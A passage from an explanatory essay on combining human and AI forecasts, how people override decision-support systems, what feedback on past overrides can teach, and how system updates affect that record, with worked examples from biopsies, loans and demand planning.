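A tie between professionals and bots is a good reason to try combining their forecasts. When two forecasts have equal typical errors, the best weight for each is one half whatever the correlation between their errors, so nobody has to estimate the correlation to set the weights. Averaging would reduce the typical error by about 5% if the correlation were 0.8, and by about 13% if it were 0.5. The correlation can't be calculated from the two teams' separate scores, so those scores aren't enough to work out how much a mixed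 team would gain.

Other studies have directly tested groups that mix people and models, with conflicting results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a study by Abels and Lenaerts of groups with 2 to 16 members, in which mixed groups of people and language models did better than groups of only people or only models. The models were more accurate individually, but people's answers were more varied, so their errors were more likely to cancel out.

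The same paper cites an experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues in which language models made their own forecasts and then saw the median human forecast. Seeing it made the models 17% to 28% more accurate. Averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still, so the models, like people, were not very good at deciding how much weight to give another forecast.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no such benefit in a tournament on the prospects of new ventures. Combining the predictions of the best human expert and the best language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a correlation of 0.67 with the results, lower than the model's alone. Larger groups also did worse than the best model. The participants differed greatly in accuracy, so these results fit the calculation above, in which averaging with a much weaker forecaster makes predictions worse. A rule that gave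 the experts a small weight might still have improved on the model alone.

The largest test reversed the usual roles by using AI to improve forecasts that were already better than the AI's. For *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) collected 4,974 yes-or-no questions with forecasts from prediction markets, groups of human forecasters or statistical models. They added predictions from four language models that could not search the web and were far behind the leading models of 2026. The best model's squared error was 25% higher than that of the existing forecasts.

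Even so, combining them reduced the squared error of the existing forecasts by 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%). The rule used settled questions to estimate separate weights for each source of forecasts. When a source had few settled questions, the rule moved that source's weights towards those for all sources together, which limits the error from estimating weights on too little data.

The models helped most where few people took part. In the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, the rule gave the models a total weight of about 0.20, compared with 0.03 in the quarter with the most. A large market may already reflect most of the information in a model's forecast, but questions that attract more people could also differ in other ways.

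On 1,173 later questions, the gain was about as large, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no gain. Tiwari and colleagues generated the models' predictions after the events, but used only models trained on data from before the forecast date. This makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that the models had access to the answers.

### When people can still override the combined forecast

If a person must make the final decision, the combined forecast becomes one more piece of advice. It already includes the person's own view, so they may count that view twice.

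In the first example, where the typical errors are 10 and 15, suppose the system forecasts 200 and the person 240. The formula gives the person a weight of 0.26 and returns about 211. If the person then averages 211 with their own 240, the final forecast is about 225, which gives their view 63% of the weight. Someone who does this every time has a typical error of 10.8, compared with 9.8 if they averaged their forecast with the system's original one and 10 if they accepted the system's forecast unchanged. A habit of averaging advice with one's own forecast can therefore do more harm when the advice is better.

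An organisation could reduce this risk by telling people that the combined forecast already includes theirs and asking them to change it only for facts they have learned since. But there is little direct evidence on how people override combined forecasts, and none of the pooling tests above measured this.

Some related findings suggest that people would accept a combined forecast more readily than the system's own. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* cites experiments by Önkal and colleagues in which people preferred human-adjusted forecasts over purely statistical ones, especially when the adjustment came with an explanation. People would then override less often, but they would not necessarily be better at identifying the combined forecasts that are wrong.

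*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate even when the researchers had instructed it to be overconfident. The experiment did not establish why. People may have learned when to trust the assistant, or talking to it may have made them think harder about the question.

A company could also use a model trained on past decisions to show people what their colleagues would probably do. The bail study gives a reason to expect mixed results. Models of the judges' own usual habits did better than the weaker judges but worse than the better ones. If every judge saw a typical decision and moved towards it, the weaker judges might improve, but the better ones might lose some of the benefit of their private information.

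Timing would matter too. When the language models in Tiwari and colleagues' study saw the existing forecast before making their own, combining the two brought only about half the benefit. People may react the same way to colleagues' forecasts, so it seems safer to collect each person's forecast before showing them anyone else's.

The system's designer can also prepare for overrides. Alur and colleagues give the example of one doctor who ignores a risk score for patients with high blood pressure and another who ignores it for patients aged 65 or over. The model that works best for one doctor's remaining patients may not work best for the other's. Alur and colleagues proved that a single score can be nearly as good as the best available model for every such doctor, if the designer groups the patients suitably and the doctors' habits follow simple patterns in the recorded facts. The guarantee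 doesn't cover a doctor who overrides the score because of something that isn't in the record.

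## Feedback on past overrides

A combining formula's weights come from past cases, and people could learn from past cases too. Someone who knew how their last few hundred overrides had turned out could stop making the kind that failed. But in many jobs, people don't see the outcomes they would need, and those who do often learn less from them than one might hope.

### What a biopsy reveals

A dermatologist who orders a biopsy learns from it whether the lesion was malignant, and so whether the AI system's recommendation was right. Without a biopsy, she usually finds out only if a cancer appears later.

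| The system recommends | She decides | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Biopsy | Whether the system was right |
| No biopsy | Biopsy (an override) | Whether her override was right |
| Biopsy | No biopsy (an override) | Nothing |
| No biopsy | No biopsy | Nothing |

She therefore gets feedback on every override towards caution but on none in the other direction. Loan officers have the same problem, because they never find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

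*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models what a supervisor can learn from such outcomes when she doesn't know whether a machine is better or worse than she is. When they disagree, she makes the better choice given her current belief about the machine. She revises that belief only after cases where she acts, such as by ordering a biopsy. The paper calls this "verification bias".

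Suppose the doctor is right about 80% of malignant lesions and 80% of benign ones. The machine is right about either 90% of each or 70% of each, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. One lesion in five is malignant, and missing a cancer is four times as bad as a needless biopsy. She should then follow the machine if she thinks it is probably more accurate than she is, and otherwise follow her own judgement.

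Now suppose the machine really is better and she follows it for 100 lesions. It recommends 26 biopsies, which find 18 cancers and 8 benign lesions. A better machine is 9/7 times as likely as a worse one to catch a given cancer, so each cancer found multiplies the odds that this machine is better by 9/7. It is a third as likely to raise a given false alarm, so each false alarm divides the odds by three. The odds change by a factor of

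(9/7)^18 × (1/3)^8 ≈ 1/71.

She has become much more doubtful of the machine, even though it is better than she is. Its main advantage is the 72 benign lesions it correctly left alone, but she gives it no credit for them because nobody biopsied them.

In practice, she would go back to her own judgement long before the hundredth case. She would then order 32 biopsies per hundred lesions and could check the machine's recommendation for each. The machine would be correct on an average of 28.8 of them, including benign lesions she had wrongly flagged. The odds that it is better than she is would rise about 40-fold per hundred lesions, so she would start following it again, her doubts would return, and she would never settle the question however many patients she saw.

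### When the supervisor gets it wrong

The conditions for each kind of failure, given in the proofs in de Véricourt and Gurkan's appendix, depend on how many cases require action. The thresholds below apply to the accuracies in the biopsy example, when the stakes make it worth following whichever is more accurate, the person or the machine.

| Share of cases that call for action | If the machine is better | If the machine is worse |
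|---|---|---|
| Up to about 33% | She never settles | She learns that it is worse |
| About 33% to 65% | She learns that it is better | She learns that it is worse |
| Above about 65% | She learns that it is better | She may become sure that it is better |

The last failure could happen to a loan officer. Suppose 70% of applicants would repay, and that among both those who would and those who wouldn't, the officer judges 80% correctly and the machine 70%. If she follows the machine for 100 applications, she makes 49 good loans and 9 bad ones. By the same calculation as before, her odds that the machine is better rise about 11-fold, because she never learns that 21 of the applicants it refused would have repaid. Had she started out sceptical and relied on her own judgement, she would probably have learned that she is the better judge, so her final belief depends on her first impression and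 on early luck.

Distrust can make things worse. If the doctor in the biopsy example gives the machine's mistakes more than about twice the weight they deserve, she eventually becomes certain that the better machine is worse.

De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that these failures disappear if the supervisor always learns the outcome. The failures also disappear if she draws the right conclusions from the cases she couldn't verify. In the biopsy example, a worse machine would recommend 38 biopsies per hundred lesions instead of 26, so even the number of recommendations is evidence of the machine's quality. But she can use this evidence only if she knows how common cancer is and how often each kind of machine errs, which real doctors seldom know exactly.

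The model is a theory that still needs testing on people. It also covers only whether the machine is better overall. Even a doctor who correctly concludes that the machine is better doesn't know which of its recommendations to reject.

### Learning when the answer is visible

Demand forecasts are easier to learn from. Sales reveal both the software's error and the planner's, which is why companies can calculate forecast value added. (Stock shortages are an exception. A shop that stocks 100 units and sells them all doesn't learn whether it could have sold 130.)

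People do need to see outcomes. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with an adviser, usually a chatbot. On the first four, some chatbots always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so conversation alone gave people almost no idea which kind of chatbot they had.

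Feedback can also teach people to tell a system's right answers from its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right, and told them after each of 50 rounds whether it was. When the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, people's accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten rounds to 86% in the last ten. Other people learned about as well when the AI was consistently over- or underconfident. In a fourth group, high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of people failed to learn this.

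That is clear evidence of better discrimination, but the conditions were favourable. People could have used the confidence scores to identify right answers 97% of the time. They also had no useful view of their own to weigh against the AI's, because the picture contained equal numbers of dots in each colour.

Outside such conditions, people learn little from each outcome. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who learned each time whether an AI had been right and then said how likely it was to be right in future. Their answer didn't change in 67.3% of cases. This may be partly because one outcome often justifies only a small change. Someone who puts the AI's accuracy at 70%, with as much confidence as ten past cases would justify, should move to only 73% after a success and 64% after a failure. Some people may not bother to report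 a change of three points.

### Feedback, training and hints

People might learn more from a summary of many cases than from seeing one outcome at a time. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a series of experiments with Australian students, who knew that their algorithm was right 70% of the time. Half the images were easy, and people working alone got about 95% of them right. On the hard ones, they did little better than chance. The best strategy was to ignore the algorithm on easy images and always follow it on hard ones.

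In the first experiment, 55 students looked for cancer in mammograms and 32 judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. The algorithm's advice appeared automatically on some images. Students overruled it on easy images when it was wrong, but on hard images they were only about 60% accurate, ten percentage points lower than if they had followed it.

The second experiment used only the dots, and its 162 students got advice only if they asked for it. Some had practised on hard images as well as easy ones. Some also got a summary after every 80 images, showing their accuracy on each kind and how many times they had asked for advice.

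| Practice on hard images | Summaries | Share of images on which students asked for advice |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 27% |
| Yes | No | 21% |
| No | Yes | 15% |
| No | No | 24% |

Practising on hard images made students ask for help more often with hard images (40% of the time, compared with 30%) but not with easy ones. Summaries had no consistent effect, and they reduced requests among students who had practised only on easy images. Liang and colleagues suspect that these students used the summaries to follow their own progress instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm.

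In the third experiment, with 65 students, the summaries showed each student's accuracy next to the algorithm's. Half the students also got a hint that the best strategy for hard images was to use the algorithm, and each summary showed them how much better or worse they would have done that way. This feedback is close to a running score of one's own judgement against the system's. Even so, the hint group asked for advice on only 56% of hard images, compared with 47% for the others, and got 65% of hard images right, compared with 63%. Neither difference was significant. However, among students who earned the top bonus, those with the hint reached the target score in more rounds (4.2 of six, compared with 3.3).

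Students could clearly see for themselves which kind of image called for help. On the hard images, they accepted most of the advice they asked for, whether it was right or wrong, and they had little evidence for rejecting it.

Feedback can also tempt people to compete with a system. Liang and colleagues describe an older experiment by Arkes and others in which people had a simple rule for predicting which students had earned honours. The rule was right 70% of the time. People who got feedback departed from the rule more than those who got none, although most would have scored higher by following it.

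### Showing forecasters their record

A pharmaceutical company gave its forecasters something like a report card in 2007. The 21 managers, each in a different country, saw statistics on how they had been adjusting the software's sales forecasts and how accurate the results were. They also learned more about how the software worked. Legerstee and Franses (2014), in *Do Experts’ SKU Forecasts Improve after Feedback?*, compared 8,411 forecasts from before the meeting with 1,941 from the three months after it. (An SKU is a single stocked product.)

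| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts left unchanged | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Forecasts raised | 57.1% | 53.6% |
| Average size of adjustment, relative to the software's forecast | 27.5% | 20.2% |
| Managers' average error compared with the software's | 9.7 units larger | 69.9 units smaller |
| Share of changes in accuracy that were for the worse | 50.4% | 49.2% |

The managers made smaller adjustments and raised fewer forecasts. Their accuracy seems to have improved, though the evidence is borderline (p = 0.066) and weaker when errors are measured relative to each product's sales. The last row, calculated from the published shares, suggests that they became hardly any better at choosing what to adjust, since an adjustment was still about as likely to worsen a forecast as to improve it.

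The study had no control group, and the later forecasts covered only October to December. Legerstee and Franses also can't separate the effect of the record from the effect of the explanation of the software.

Newer evidence on feedback about people's use of automation is also discouraging. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, cites a 2025 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which feedback meant to calibrate people's trust did little to improve accuracy, while greater transparency helped them use the automation correctly.

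### What to record

The report card gave managers overall figures, which may be too coarse to show them which overrides to stop making. Suppose a merchant has overridden 90 demand forecasts. Thirty of the overrides were based on news from a supplier and reduced the error by 25 units on average. The merchant made the other 60 just because the forecast looked too low, and they increased the error by 8 units on average. Across all 90, the error fell by an average of 3 units per override, which suggests carrying on as before. A breakdown by reason suggests keeping the overrides based on supplier news and dropping the others.

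A useful record of overrides needs the system's original recommendation, the person's decision, the reason for it and the outcome. If the software overwrites the recommendation with the final number, nobody can compare the two. The company should also keep the cases where people followed the system, because they show which errors people failed to override.

Even a complete record can mislead when only the chosen action has a visible outcome. People choose which recommendations to override, so the cases they override differ from the ones they don't. Statistical adjustment may not fix this, because the person may have acted on something that isn't in the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses this problem for judges. A company can get a fair comparison by blocking some overrides at random, as Zalando did with its managers' price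 cuts.

A hospital can't randomly cancel biopsies that a doctor thinks are necessary, but it could follow up every patient who didn't have one, or ask a second doctor to examine a random sample of those patients. Either would reveal some of the outcomes that the supervisor in the biopsy model never sees.

### How many overrides it takes

Even a fair record of past overrides reflects a lot of luck. Suppose each override either beats the recommendation or loses to it by the same amount, so that a 50% success rate breaks even. After 100 overrides, someone who chooses at random has an 18% chance of at least 55 successes. Someone whose true success rate is 55% has an 18% chance of 50 or fewer successes.

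A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference from 50% where none exists, and to want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of overrides needed to tell 55% from 50% is then

[(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780.

| True success rate | Overrides needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 70% | about 50 |

A person who overrides the system five times a week would take three years to reach 780 overrides. The bail judges described earlier averaged about 110 each over three and a half years, so even if they had known every outcome, few could have learned from their own record whether they were slightly better than chance.

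Larger outcomes matter more in real life, and giving them more weight usually adds noise. In Legerstee and Franses's study, managers beat the software by about 70 units on average after receiving feedback, but the result for a single forecast typically varied by about 2,100 units. Reliably detecting that average advantage would take nearly 7,000 forecasts.

A company can learn sooner whether a type of override helps by pooling similar overrides from many people, such as all those based on supplier news. Ranking individuals is riskier. If 20 people each make 100 overrides at random, with a 50% chance of success each time, the best of them will typically have about 59 successes and look skilled.

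### After an update

Developers may change the system long before anyone has made 780 overrides. The person in the earlier hundred-case example overrides 30% of the system's errors and 5% of its right recommendations, so six of their ten overrides succeed when the system is right 80% of the time. If an update raises its accuracy to 90% and the person's skill stays the same, only three of their 7.5 overrides per hundred cases succeed, or 40%. A record that combines 100 overrides from before the update with 50 from after it would show 80 successes in 150, or 53%, which would suggest that the person's overrides help even though they now do more harm than good.

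An update can also change which cases the system gets wrong. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, imagines a doctor who enters the same facts for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where users can't understand how or why an update has changed a system. The newer diagnosis may be wrong, and what the doctor has learned about the old version's mistakes may no longer apply. Two hospitals that update the same system on their own patients can end up with different versions, so a doctor's record at one hospital may be a poor guide to when to override the system at the other.

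Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that even an update that makes predictions more accurate can conflict with what users have learned from experience. Hatherley reports that in experiments by Bansal and others, people's results with the system fell sharply after an update and recovered as they learned its new behaviour. People may adapt in the same way when a system gets worse. In chess data that Liu reanalysed, a drop in the AI's quality sharply reduced performance, which then partly recovered, though the data covered only ten rounds after the change.

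Each entry in the record should therefore include the system's version. The company can also run the new version on old cases and compare its answers with people's past decisions. This makes the new version look better than it is if it was trained on those cases, and people may have decided differently if they had seen its recommendations instead of the old version's.

Written reasons help here too. If the update gives the system a calendar of promotions, the merchant's past success in adjusting for promotions is no longer a reason to keep adjusting for them. But if the system still doesn't use what suppliers say, the merchant's record with supplier news is still useful evidence.
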